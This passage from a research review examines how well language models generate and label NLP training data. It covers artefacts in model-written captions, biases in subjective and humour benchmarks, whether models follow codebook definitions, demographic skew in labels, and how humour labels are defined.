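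GPT-4's labels were much easier to guess than SNLI's, but GPT-4 followed the instructions about as accurately as SNLI's crowd workers did, so poor labels don't explain the difference. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each dataset by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. They agreed with 89.7% of Llama's labels and 83.7% of Mistral's. They dropped a fourth model, Google's PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels.

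To find the words responsible, Proebsting and Poliak calculated how often each word came with each label:

p(label | word) = number of second sentences with both the word and the label / number of second sentences with the word

The three labels are equally common in the model-written data, so a word unrelated to the label would score about 0.33 for each. The researchers called a word a give-away if it scored at least 0.8 for one label. They also looked at how often it occurred, since a rare word can't help a classifier much. "Motion" scores 0.97 for entailment in SNLI but appears only 32 times. The table shows the most frequent give-away for each label.

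| Label | Crowd workers' word | Score | Occurrences | GPT-4's word | Score | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Humans | 0.95 | 128 | person | 0.85 | 11,764 |
| Neutral | tall | 0.85 | 418 | to | 0.85 | 7,087 |
| Contradiction | sleeping | 0.84 | 1,747 | swimming | 0.92 | 16,281 |

The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's data, so roughly one in five of its false captions must contain it. The phrase works well in a single false caption, since people who are hiking or playing the guitar are almost certainly not swimming in a pool. But the model received each request separately, without access to the thousands of times it had already given the same answer. SNLI used many crowd workers with different routines and advised them not to reuse sentences. Mistral's model was just as repetitive as GPT-4, using "sitting on a bench" more than 10,000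 times.

The models also reused wording from the examples in the instructions. Mistral's model began so many true captions with "There", as in the example "There are animals outdoors", that the word scores 0.99 for entailment. The crowd workers had read the same example, but "There" does not reveal the label in their captions.

Many of the give-aways in the models' text also appear in people's. A classifier trained on the crowd workers' sentences scored 72% on other sentences by crowd workers and 88% on GPT-4's, although it had never seen any text by GPT-4, so GPT-4 must use these give-aways more regularly than people do. The reverse did not hold, as classifiers trained on one language model's text did much better on text from the other models than on SNLI. Having several models write a dataset would therefore probably add less variety than having several people write it.

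GPT-4 doesn't seem to have copied SNLI. Its captions shared few words with the crowd workers' captions for the same photo and label, and Proebsting and Poliak read thousands of examples and concluded that the models had not paraphrased SNLI either. The models may still have picked up SNLI's general style in training. The researchers wanted to check this with models whose training data is public, but those models couldn't write accurate enough captions.

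### Stereotypes in the captions

Proebsting and Poliak also looked for words that occur together with "man" or "woman" more often than chance would predict. They used pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of p(both words) / (p(first word) × p(second word)), which is zero when two words are unrelated. In the crowd workers' captions, the words most associated with women include "mascara", "yoga" and "cakes", and those most associated with men include "wrestling" and "poker". In GPT-4's captions, "oven", "baking" and "bikini" are associated with women, and "mowing" and "football" with men. Some associations don't fit the stereotypes, such as the one between "woman" and "scientist" in the text by Llama and Mistral's model.

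These lists show that people and models used similar stereotypes, but not which used them more. A word could be listed after only three joint occurrences, and the lists don't show how many captions are stereotyped.

The lists showed no clear stereotypes about race, possibly because the models mentioned race much less often than the crowd workers did. A dataset can therefore do well on a test for racial stereotypes because it rarely mentions race, and a classifier trained on it would have few examples of sentences that do.

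These results describe the unfiltered output of 2023 models given a single prompt. Most makers of synthetic datasets filter what they generate, and a simple limit on repeated phrases would remove many of the examples that mention swimmers. Proebsting and Poliak present their results as a warning against using such output unfiltered.

### Do artefacts harm the trained model?

An artefact only does harm if a model learns to rely on it. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) tested for such reliance on a well-known shortcut, the assumption that a sentence follows from any other sentence that contains all its words. The shortcut fails, for example, with "The judge was paid by the lawyer", which does not imply "The judge paid the lawyer".

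Zhang and Pavlick trained a small Llama 2 model to write pairs in the style of MultiNLI and generated 1.8 million of them. The share of entailed pairs with complete word overlap rose from 1.6% in the human data to 3.9% in the synthetic data. But overlap also became more common under the other two labels, so it was hardly a better clue to entailment. When we apply the give-away formula to their counts, the score of word overlap for entailment rises only from 0.90 to 0.92.

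The researchers then took six classifiers, each already trained on a different share of the human-written pairs, from none to all, and trained them further on up to 73,000 synthetic pairs. They expected accuracy to rise on ordinary test pairs and fall on HANS, a test set designed to catch shortcuts of this kind. Only one of the six clearly showed this pattern. The classifier that had seen the most human data also lost accuracy on HANS, but the loss didn't grow steadily with the amount of synthetic data. In most comparisons, adding human data led to somewhat better HANS accuracy than adding synthetic data.

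Zhang and Pavlick also selected synthetic pairs so that complete overlap always meant entailment. Accuracy then dropped towards zero on the HANS pairs where the shortcut fails. So the experiment could detect harm, and a strong enough artefact does cause it.

This is good evidence that a mild increase in an artefact need not matter. It is less reassuring about GPT-4's captions, because "swimming" appears in about a third of all contradictions there, while complete overlap appeared in fewer than 4% of the entailed pairs here. The generator had also trained on MultiNLI's human-written pairs, which probably kept its output closer to those pairs than a prompt with one example would. The experiment covers only one round of generation, so it can't show the effect of repeated training on generated data.

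### Objective and subjective tasks

Inference has fairly strict definitions, and a model that can apply them can write correct examples. For a label such as "funny", the examples also need to cover the range of things people laugh at. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared ten tasks to study how much this matters. They asked 54 crowd workers to compare the tasks in pairs and say which was more objective. For each task, they had GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, write 3,000 texts per label. They trained classifiers on these texts and tested the classifiers on real texts.

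The researchers used two kinds of prompt. Zero-shot prompts contained only instructions. Few-shot prompts also included a few real labeled texts, drawn at random for each request from a pool containing 10% of the real training data.

The table gives BERT's results as macro-F1, a score out of 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms and gives each label equal weight. With two equally common labels, random guessing scores about 50. The last column shows the score of a classifier trained directly on the pool of real examples.

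| Task | All real text | Zero-shot text | Few-shot text | Example pool only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 95.3 | 89.3 | 91.5 | 93.1 |
| Relations between named things | 98.6 | 92.4 | 96.4 | 96.8 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 87.6 | 81.2 | 81.1 | 77.4 |
| Spam text messages | 97.2 | 93.8 | 94.3 | 98.2 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 93.7 | 72.7 | 81.9 | 92.5 |
| Irony in tweets | 72.2 | 63.4 | 81.5 | 67.3 |
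| Emotions in tweets | 77.7 | 58.1 | 64.6 | 64.5 |
| Sarcasm in headlines | 89.9 | 51.1 | 63.6 | 76.1 |
| Sentiment in financial news | 83.2 | 48.2 | 70.6 | 72.5 |
| Humour | 97.0 | 56.0 | 86.9 | 94.8 |

The crowd workers rated the first four tasks as the least subjective. Replacing real text with zero-shot text lowered scores by an average of 5.5 points on these tasks and 27.4 points on the other six.

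Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 doesn't capture the full variety of subjective language. Its texts were generally less varied than real ones, and the gap was larger for subjective tasks. There was a similar pattern within eight of the ten tasks, where classifiers trained on zero-shot text did better on texts whose label people agreed about. Classifiers trained on real text also did better on these texts, but the difference was usually smaller.

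The researchers' own ideas also affected the synthetic texts. Their humour prompt explained what makes a text funny and listed sarcasm and irony, double meanings, parody and satire, and absurdity. GPT-3.5 then wrote examples to fit. Such a prompt works like a codebook for the writer, so jokes that fit neither the list nor the kinds of humour the model learned in training are unlikely to appear.

### What the humour benchmark measures

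The fall from 97.0 to 56.0 for humour is the most striking result in the table, but it may not mainly reflect humour. The real texts come from the dataset in *ColBERT* (Annamoradnejad and Zoghi, 2020), which combines 100,000 jokes from Reddit with 100,000 headlines from the Huffington Post. The label records where a text came from, so every joke counts as humorous, however bad, and every headline as not humorous.

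Annamoradnejad and Zoghi knew that differences in style could reveal the label, and criticised earlier datasets for this. They kept only texts of 10 to 18 words and removed the extra capital letters from the headlines, but a classifier that only counts words still reached 87.6% accuracy on their data. Pairing jokes with non-jokes from other sources is common in humour research, according to the survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025).

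Baranov, Kniazhevsky and Braslavski (2023), in *You Told Me That Joke Twice*, tested the classifier that Annamoradnejad and Zoghi had trained and published. It marked as humorous 97% of the dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*, 95% of the dialogue from the horror series *The Walking Dead*, and only 11% of the headlines from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. We would expect these results from a classifier that had learned to tell headlines from other writing. The published classifier also failed almost completely on headlines that people had edited to make them funny or serious.

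Matching the format of the texts more closely may not be enough. *What do Humor Classifiers Learn?* (Inácio, Gonçalo Oliveira and Wick-Pedro, 2023) examines a Portuguese dataset that pairs satirical headlines with real ones, and question-and-answer jokes with trivia questions. The best classifier had an F1 score of 99.6%, but relied mostly on features such as full stops and question words.

There are therefore two possible reasons why zero-shot text did so badly on humour. GPT-3.5's jokes may have been too narrow a sample of what people find funny. Or the problem may have been its non-jokes, because it was prompted for short texts without humour, with no mention of headlines. A classifier trained on those texts couldn't learn the benchmark's shortcut, so its poor score doesn't show how well it recognised jokes.

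The sarcasm task has a similar flaw, since its sarcastic headlines come from *The Onion* and the rest from the Huffington Post. But its prompt did ask for headlines, and the score still fell by 38.8 points, so a mismatch of format can't explain everything. The four subjective tasks other than humour and sarcasm lost 21 points on average, about four times the loss on the less subjective tasks. Li and colleagues' general conclusion is therefore better supported than their most striking example. They also acknowledge that the tasks differ in other ways, such as the specialist knowledge needed for financial news.

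### What human examples bring back

Adding real examples to the prompt raised the humour score from 56.0 to 86.9. The examples gave GPT-3.5 a wider range of jokes, but they also revealed that the non-jokes were headlines, so some of the gain may come from reproducing that artefact. Testing both classifiers on jokes and non-jokes from the same source would help to show how much.

In seven of the ten tasks, the pool of human examples was also more useful on its own than the few-shot text GPT-3.5 wrote from it. On humour, a classifier trained only on the pool scored 94.8, and adding the synthetic text lowered this to 93.3. In five tasks, though, combining the two was better than using the pool alone. A developer with enough human examples to guide a model should probably try training on them directly first, and then check whether adding synthetic text helps.

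Irony is the main exception. BERT scored 81.5 when trained on few-shot text, against 67.3 when trained on the pool that supplied the examples and 72.2 on the full set of real tweets. Li and colleagues got much the same result with a second classifier, so it is unlikely to be specific to BERT. They suggest that language models may be good at writing ironic tweets because these are a form of creative writing with few rules.

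Alternatively, GPT-3.5 may have written clearer examples than people do. Irony in a real tweet often depends on knowing the writer or the occasion, and Li and colleagues' crowd workers agreed about it barely more than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.03). A classifier might learn more from obvious cases, even if it later has to judge unclear ones. But the low agreement could also reflect careless work. The same study found an alpha of only 0.19 for film reviews, most of which are presumably easy to classify as positive or negative.

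### Results with newer models

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 are far behind current models. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, provide more recent evidence from Llama 3.1, Qwen 3, Olmo 3 and Gemma 3, which came out in 2024 and 2025. They compared classifiers trained on human and synthetic text for two fairly subjective tasks, but did not repeat the SNLI or humour experiments.

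A classifier trained on human text rated sentences from film reviews on a five-level scale, from very negative to very positive, and was right 58.1% of the time. Classifiers trained on text from four of the newer models were right 38.3% to 43.0% of the time. On emotions in tweets, the classifier trained on human text scored 59.0 out of 100, and those trained on synthetic text scored 26.4 to 40.8. The synthetic examples were mostly easier to learn than the human ones, which fits the earlier findings about repetitive writing.

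Removing near-duplicates did not close the gap for Lago and colleagues, who often had to generate between 3 and 25 times as much text as they needed so that enough would be left. Some of the gap may come from labels rather than a lack of variety. If a model draws the line between "positive" and "very positive" in a different place from the people who labelled the test set, a classifier trained on its text will make mistakes however varied the text is.

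These were small models, with at most 27 billion parameters, so the results are only weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. The gap might be much larger or smaller in those models.

Lago and colleagues also found that adding examples to the prompt had no consistent effect on how easy the synthetic texts were to learn. This seems to conflict with the large gains Li and colleagues found from few-shot prompting, but the two studies measured different things and chose examples differently. Lago and colleagues used the same few examples for every request in a dataset, while Li and colleagues drew new ones each time. The benefit of few-shot prompting may depend more on how many different human texts the prompts include over the whole run than on whether each prompt contains an example.

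## What changes when a language model assigns the labels

When people wrote the texts and a model only assigns the labels, the dataset keeps whatever variety those people put into it. But the model learned a meaning for "toxic" before it received the codebook, and it may apply that meaning instead of the written definition.

A typical labelling prompt names the task, gives a definition and perhaps some labelled examples, adds the text to be labelled, and ends with a cue such as "Answer:". The model then assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Researchers either take the most probable label or rescale the probabilities of the allowed labels so that they add up to 1. If "toxic" gets 0.56, "harmless" gets 0.24, and other words share the remaining 0.20, the rescaled probabilities are 0.70 and 0.30.

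Those probabilities depend on the prompt and the model's training. Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of text, including moderation policies, arguments about toxicity, and posts that people have called toxic. They then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, which also affects what it treats as offensive. The word "toxic" in a prompt therefore influences the answer even if the prompt doesn't define it.

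The model's learned idea of a label may not match the codebook's definition. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, give the example of "you are awful at this". A games company might count this as toxic because it insults another player, but it wouldn't be hate speech because it doesn't attack a protected group.

### Comparing a model's definition with the dataset's

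In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), the same three researchers tested whether models label more accurately when their idea of a category is close to the dataset's. They asked each model to describe in its own words what content counts as, say, toxic. They then compared this description with the dataset's definition, using software that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two lists a and b, the score is

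similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The researchers averaged the scores from six such programs, so that the result would not depend on one of them.

They did this for nine models and six datasets (54 pairs), and had each model label 1,000 texts per dataset. A simple correlation between similarity and accuracy would be misleading because the datasets differ in other ways. Similarity was lowest for Jigsaw, a set of forum comments that was also the hardest to label. But Jigsaw's definition is a single sentence, while the others describe both what counts and what doesn't, and this alone might lower its similarity score.

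Casanova and colleagues therefore removed the average differences between datasets. The partial correlation that remained was 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62), so within a dataset, models whose descriptions were closer to the definition tended to label more accurately. Similarity accounts for about 17% of the remaining variation in accuracy (0.41 squared).

The models might instead have done well because they had seen the test texts in training. To check, the researchers gave them the first 40% of each text and compared their continuations with the actual text. Models that reproduced more of the texts were not more accurate.

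The result is only a correlation. The analysis controls for the dataset but not for the model, so more capable models might both write better descriptions and assign better labels. A model's description of toxicity is also only indirect evidence of the standard it applies, as a person's would be. But the check needs no labelled data, and it is close to asking annotators directly what they think the label covers, which researchers studying human annotators rarely do.

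### What better prompts fixed

If a model has the wrong idea, a developer can try to correct it with a better prompt. Casanova and colleagues first collected zero-shot labels from prompts that only named the task. They then added the dataset's definition, four labelled examples, or both, and measured how often a wrong label became right:

rescue rate = errors that the new prompt corrects / errors with the original prompt

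The overall rescue rate was 34.8%, so nearly two-thirds of the errors remained. According to the paper's appendix, this average includes prompts with definitions borrowed from other datasets, so it doesn't measure only the effect of better prompts. We can estimate that effect from the results for the correct definition, which changed 11.3% of the labels and raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. With only two possible labels, every change either corrects an error or creates one, so the definition must have corrected about 6.5 labels in every 100 and introduced errors in about 4.8. The models originally got 19.7 in every 100 wrong, so the definition fixed about a third of their errors, close to the published rate.

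The researchers also asked the models to rate their confidence in each label from 0 to 100. New prompts corrected 51.8% of errors made with a confidence of 60 to 70, but only 20.8% of those made with a confidence above 90. In a separate test of repeated correction, the researchers gave six models examples, then the definition, and finally a request to reconsider, while showing them their previous answers. After all three steps, the models had corrected only 18.7% of their errors.

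An "error" here is any label that differs from the dataset's. Some of the dataset's labels are probably wrong or debatable, and a good prompt shouldn't change a model's answer to match those. This might explain some of the confident errors that no prompt could fix.

Adding a definition or examples to the prompt also helped more on tasks other than toxicity. On two datasets about irony and subjective language, average accuracy was 65.1% with neither, 68.5% with the definition and 78.8% with four examples.

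### What happens when the definition is wrong

Casanova and colleagues also gave models definitions from other datasets, and this changed the labels. Narrow definitions, which covered only attacks on identity groups, made the share of texts labelled toxic 7 to 12 percentage points too low. Broad ones, which also covered rudeness, made it 9 to 13 points too high. On comments from the Fox News website, average accuracy was 78.4% with one borrowed definition and 61.6% with another.

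Confidence hardly changed, averaging 87.0 with no definition, 88.1 with the correct one, and between 85.0 and 90.6 with the wrong ones. This isn't surprising, since nothing in the prompt shows that the definition comes from elsewhere. A model can assign high confidence to a label that fits the definition it was given without having any information about whether that definition is correct. So a developer who keeps only high-confidence labels won't catch a mistake in the codebook.

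These definitions were all plausible accounts of toxicity. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used a harsher test, which kept the definitions in a codebook unchanged but attached each one to a different label, so that the definition of a march might appear under "rally". A model that follows the codebook should then label marches as rallies. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B, a small model, on 1,000 texts from each of three political datasets, averaged over ten rearrangements.

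| Dataset | Labels in codebook | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Did neither | Random choice would follow the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests in the United States | 8 | 10.8% | 55.8% | 33.5% | 12.5% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12 | 12.9% | 20.9% | 66.2% | 8.3% |
| Policies in party manifestos | 49 | 3.2% | 30.3% | 66.5% | 2.0% |

Mistral followed the new definitions about as often as random guessing would. It was a weak annotator even with the normal codebook, with F1 scores from about 40 to 66 out of 100, so a figure near 100% was unlikely. But a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, also kept the original label more often than it followed the new definition on all three datasets. On a smaller sample, it followed the new definition for 24.5% of texts about protests, 24.5% of those about violence and none of those from manifestos.

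Further training on the datasets' human labels made the models keep the original label 5 to 29 percentage points more often, but didn't reliably make them follow the definitions more. Better accuracy can therefore come from learning past annotators' habits rather than from applying the codebook more faithfully.

The examples in the prompt had much more influence. When every definition had a new label but the examples still had their old ones, Mistral's F1 against the new scheme was about 2 out of 100. It rose to between 49 and 70 when Mishra and colleagues relabelled the examples to match. A team that revises its definitions but keeps its old examples may therefore still get labels that follow the old rules.

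It is debatable whether a model should pass this test. A person who found the definition of a march under "rally" might reasonably assume a printing error, and Mishra and colleagues did not try the altered codebooks on people. They also point out that their test examines which label goes with which definition, not whether models can learn a new boundary for a category. Casanova and colleagues' results suggest that definitions can shift such boundaries. Together, the two studies suggest that a codebook can somewhat broaden or narrow what a model counts as "toxic", but is unlikely to give a familiar word a quite different meaning. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) swapped and altered definitions in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* and reached a similar conclusion. Models often relied on what they had already learned, especially in general tasks, while explicit definitions helped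 more in specialised ones.

### The case that models label as well as people

These studies treat a dataset's labels or its codebook as correct and count every departure from them as a model error. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) instead compared models with people who had the same instructions. They took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published political science studies, such as whether a text concerns taxes or uses moral rhetoric, and drew 100 texts per study. The three authors, all PhD students trained in political science, labelled the texts without discussing difficult cases. Thirteen models, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, labelled the same texts.

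In the seven studies where the authors agreed with each other most, their average alpha was 0.61, and all the models except Mistral 7B, 12 in total, had alphas between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven studies, the authors' alpha was 0.28, and the same 12 models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44 with them.

People and models also had trouble with the same texts. In the first group of studies, when two of the authors agreed on a text, the models matched the third author's label about 89% of the time. When the two disagreed, the models matched the third only 66% of the time. The models also disagreed more with each other on texts that divided the authors. Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement among the models as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer yes. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they are evenly split. The average was 0.075 for texts on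 which all three authors agreed and 0.250 for the rest, which is close to the value for an 11-to-2 split.

This suggests that unclear texts and unclear rules cause much of the disagreement that other studies blame on models. To test this, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for one of the harder tasks, about an adversary's domestic politics, to make its inclusion and exclusion rules more explicit. Agreement among the authors rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64 with them. Two small models did worse with the longer rules. Nakamura and colleagues also propose using disagreement between models to find gaps in a codebook.

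The 165 crowd workers each labelled 20 texts from one study. They found the same texts difficult but agreed with the authors less than the models did. If a team would otherwise use untrained crowd workers, a model may well be the better choice.

The comparison with the authors calls for caution. They prepared the codebooks themselves, so they may have shared an unwritten understanding of the tasks. They compared some of their labels with those of the original annotators or of specialists, and found no systematic sign that they disagreed with these people more than with each other. But they had no practice round or training on the individual tasks, and they acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. If so, matching them is too easy a standard, particularly on the hardest task, emotive rhetoric, where their alpha was −0.02, no better than chance.

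GPT-5.5 also helped to draft the codebooks before labelling texts with them, so the wording may have suited models. This is less of a concern because the main results were the same for three studies with original, more detailed codebooks. But all the tasks were yes-or-no questions, so they don't show how well models would do with the 49 categories of the manifesto dataset.

A more basic problem is that equal agreement doesn't mean equal bias. In the earlier example, annotators who were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes agreed on 68% of items. A model that always mislabels the same 20% of items, perhaps because it misreads sarcasm, would also agree with each of them on 68%, so agreement rates can't distinguish it from another person. But although a majority vote among the people corrects many of their mistakes, running the model again would not correct any of the model's.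 If the people also misread sarcasm, they agree with the model more often, and nothing in the data reveals the mistake.

Nakamura and colleagues found that people and models struggle with the same texts. This makes it less likely, at least for these tasks, that models have a large blind spot that people don't share. However, a slant that affects one text in twenty would barely change the study's averages.

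### How far the findings conflict

In Casanova and colleagues' study, zero-shot labels matched the dataset's about 80% of the time. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, two authors gave the same label to an average of 81% of texts. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that the same level of agreement can look like a 20% error rate when measured against a gold label and like human performance when measured against another person's labels.

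Newer models probably explain only a little of the difference. Nakamura and colleagues included models from 2026, but Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model used in both studies, also agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Nakamura and colleagues also found that recent medium-sized and large models performed about equally well, which suggests that the texts and codebooks limited agreement.

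The tasks and instructions probably matter more. Many of the political science questions use words in roughly their ordinary sense, so a model relying on its prior idea of "taxes" would usually give the answer the codebook requires. Casanova and colleagues' datasets define toxicity in competing ways, and Mishra and colleagues deliberately define labels in ways that conflict with their usual meaning. High agreement on the political science questions doesn't show that a model would follow the codebook in these other cases.

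A recent model will probably label about as reliably as another careful reader when a category matches common usage. But there is good evidence that many models only partly follow a codebook's definition when it gives a common word an unusual meaning. The studies behind that evidence did not include the leading models of 2026, which may follow such definitions better.

### Whose judgements the labels match

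If the labels are meant to reflect a population's judgements, it matters whose judgements a model reproduces. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared about 75,000 labels for toxicity, offensiveness and politeness from three models with the labels of individual annotators whose gender, race and education were known. The models showed little demographic skew, with results between 0.46 and 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 means no preference between two groups.

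The direction also varied, with the models agreeing more with white annotators in two of the datasets and with non-white annotators in another. How much people disagreed about a text predicted the models' agreement with an annotator far better than any demographic characteristic did, which fits Nakamura and colleagues' findings.

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested 23 models with public weights and found that, on average over three tasks, the models best matched white and college-educated annotators. They compared the model's probabilities for a five-point scale with the spread of ratings in each group, and calculated how much probability would have to move, and how far, to make the two the same. For models trained to follow instructions, the gap between white and Black annotators on this measure was equivalent to moving about 19% of the probability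 by one point on the scale.

Two of Occhipinti and colleagues' three tasks come from POPQUORN, a collection of rated comments and emails. Brown and colleagues found more agreement with white annotators in the same two datasets, so the skew may depend on the texts and annotators in that collection. Minority groups also had fewer annotators per text, which makes their ratings harder to match. When Occhipinti and colleagues corrected for this, the gaps shrank, but the order of the groups stayed the same for instruction-trained models. There is probably a modest skew on some tasks, but the evidence doesn't show one that holds for all labelling.

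### Errors that lean towards respectable answers

A model can match all demographic groups equally well and still lean in one direction. People answering surveys tend to give answers that make them look good, a pattern called social-desirability bias. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tests for a similar pattern in three instruction-trained models with 7 billion parameters each. The table shows the results for hate speech and tweets about abortion.

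| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets marked hateful | Estimated share hateful | Estimated share against abortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% | 27.9% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% | 43.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% | 43.9% |
| Dataset's labels | – | – | 43.0% | 67.5% |

Zephyr's estimate of the share of hateful tweets exactly matches the dataset, but only because its errors cancel out. It caught 68.4% of the hateful tweets, and those it caught make up 29.4% of the whole set. It also wrongly marked 23.9% of the other tweets as hateful, which adds another 13.6% of the set, for a total of 43.0%. Anyone who checked only the total would miss both errors. On a similar task, Zephyr failed to mark 72.9% of offensive tweets.

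All three models underestimated opposition to abortion and labelled too many tweets neutral. Kotte tried prompts that stressed safety and fairness, described the model as a labelling function, or asked for reasoning before the answer. None worked consistently. Asking for reasoning raised Mistral's estimate of opposition from 43.9% to 53.9%, but the safety prompt lowered it to 37.1%.

These are clear errors in a consistent direction, but the name Kotte gives them goes beyond the evidence. A model with a broader definition of hate speech than the dataset's annotators used would also mark too many tweets as hateful, even if it had no tendency towards respectable answers. A model that assigns a stance only when the text states one explicitly would label many hints neutral, much as van der Velden and colleagues' strict standard did with vague political sentences. The three models also differ in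 too many ways to show which part of their training is responsible. An error of 24 to 40 percentage points still matters to someone measuring public opinion, whatever its cause.

### Whether models flatten disagreement

A single label per text discards disagreement, as a majority vote does. A model's probabilities could preserve some of it if they were more spread out for texts that people disagree about. But instruction training seems to concentrate the probabilities on far fewer labels. Occhipinti and colleagues measured how evenly models spread their probabilities over the five-point scale, from 0 for a single answer to 1 for an even spread. The average was 0.92 for models without instruction training and 0.27 for models with it.

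An even spread of probabilities across labels isn't necessarily accurate, since a model that knew nothing about the text would produce one too. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites work by Kulmizev and colleagues in which the probabilities partly matched patterns of human disagreement, though the match varied between models. It is unclear whether reasoning before answering helps. Xu and Jurgens cite one study in which it improved models' estimates of disagreement and another in which long reasoning mainly led models to settle on one answer.

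Using several models preserves some disagreement, since the labels from Nakamura and colleagues' models differed most on the texts that divided people. These differences identify contested texts, but they don't show which people hold which view.

### Asking a model to label as someone else

Some researchers try to recover those views by telling a model whom to imitate. Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, used such prompts to test 17 models for bias. They gave the models comments in Bangla and changed only the annotator's stated identity, for example from male to female. They counted a change in the label as evidence of annotator bias.

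A label that changes with the annotator's identity is an error if the labels are meant to follow a written definition. If they are meant to represent how women and men judge a comment, some labels should change. Hasan and colleagues had one gold label per comment and no separate labels from each group, so they couldn't tell an accurate change from a stereotyped one. A model could also pass their test by giving the same wrong label every time.

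Their other results are easier to interpret. Several models labelled poorly, and their answers changed with the wording of the instructions. GPT-4o mini had an F1 score of 42.4 out of 100 when told to label as a politician. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but the results are a reason not to assume that findings from English apply to languages with less training data.

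Occhipinti and colleagues had the group labels that this test lacked. If a model imitates a group well, its ratings should shift by as much as the group's ratings differ from the average. The table compares that shift with the group's actual difference for instruction-trained models, with ratings from 0 to 1.

| Task and group in the prompt | Group's real difference from the average | Change in the models' ratings |
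|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black annotators | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Offensiveness, white annotators | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Politeness, Asian annotators | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The models exaggerated a real difference for Black annotators, showed a difference for women that hardly exists, and reversed the difference in Asian annotators' politeness ratings. For offensiveness, telling a model to answer as a Black annotator made its ratings less like those of real Black annotators than giving it no identity. The ratings of models without instruction training moved closer to those of every group on average, so the problem seems to arise during instruction training.

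The case for imitation is stronger when the goal is to estimate a group's average opinion. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. It compared the answers with the judgements of at least 50 members of the group for each of 120 comments. For women, a single estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. The models also estimated the group's opinion better than individual people did, even those who belonged to the group.

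One person's yes or no is a very noisy estimate of the percentage of a group that would say yes. If 40% of women find a comment toxic, the average of n women's labels has an expected squared error of 0.4 × 0.6 / n. With four women that is 0.06, or a typical error of about 24 percentage points. A model as accurate as four women's labels is useful when a team can afford only one or two labels per text, but it can't replace a proper survey.

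Amin and colleagues also found limits to this advantage. Errors grew as groups became more specific and were generally larger for minority groups. Turning on a model's reasoning mode sometimes made its estimates worse, because the model rated the comment against a general standard of toxicity instead of estimating what the group would think.

The two studies of imitation measure different things, so both can be right. Groups often differ only slightly in their average ratings, so a model that predicts people's reactions well in general will come close to most groups' averages, even if it can't predict the differences between groups. Amin and colleagues tested that ability separately by comparing how men and non-binary people judged the same comments. People asked to guess the differences did better than most of the models.

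## Humour: what people find funny and what models pick

The label "humorous" may mean that an annotator recognised a joke, understood it or found it funny, and we need to know which before asking whether a model can predict what a group finds funny. *#HashtagWars* (Potash, Romanov and Rumshisky, 2016) collected jokes that viewers of an American comedy show tweeted in response to its topics. For a topic that combined books with fast food, one viewer wrote "As I Lay Dying of congestive heart failure". Most people will recognise this as a joke, but those who have never heard of William Faulkner's novel *As I Lay Dying* won't get it, and those who have may still not find it funny.

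A humour label can therefore answer three different questions, each with its own target.

| Question | Target | Why two annotators might disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Did the writer mean it as a joke? | The writer's intention, which is an external fact | One of them misread the text |
| Do I get it? | Whether this reader sees the point | Only one of them knows the reference |
| Is it funny to me? | The judgements of a named population | They have different tastes |

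An annotator makes a mistake by failing to notice a joke, but not by disliking it, which is a matter of taste. Missing a joke's reference distorts the labels only if the intended audience would know it.

Many datasets merge these questions. *ColBERT*'s labels, for example, depend only on whether a text came from a collection of jokes, so they can't show whether anyone laughed. In *From Generalized Laughter to Personalized Chuckles*, Bielaniewicz and Kazienko (2023) combined nine datasets to predict individual people's sense of humour, and counted every label other than zero as "funny". In one of these datasets, annotators who recognise a tweet as humorous then score it from 1 ("not funny") to 5. A joke that everybody scored 1 would therefore count as funny.

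*SemEval-2020 Task 7* (2020), which describes a competition on edited news headlines, criticises yes-or-no labels for ignoring degrees of funniness. Potash and colleagues took their labels from a television show that picked ten favourite tweets on each topic and one winner, so they describe the labels as "gold" only for the show's own sense of humour.

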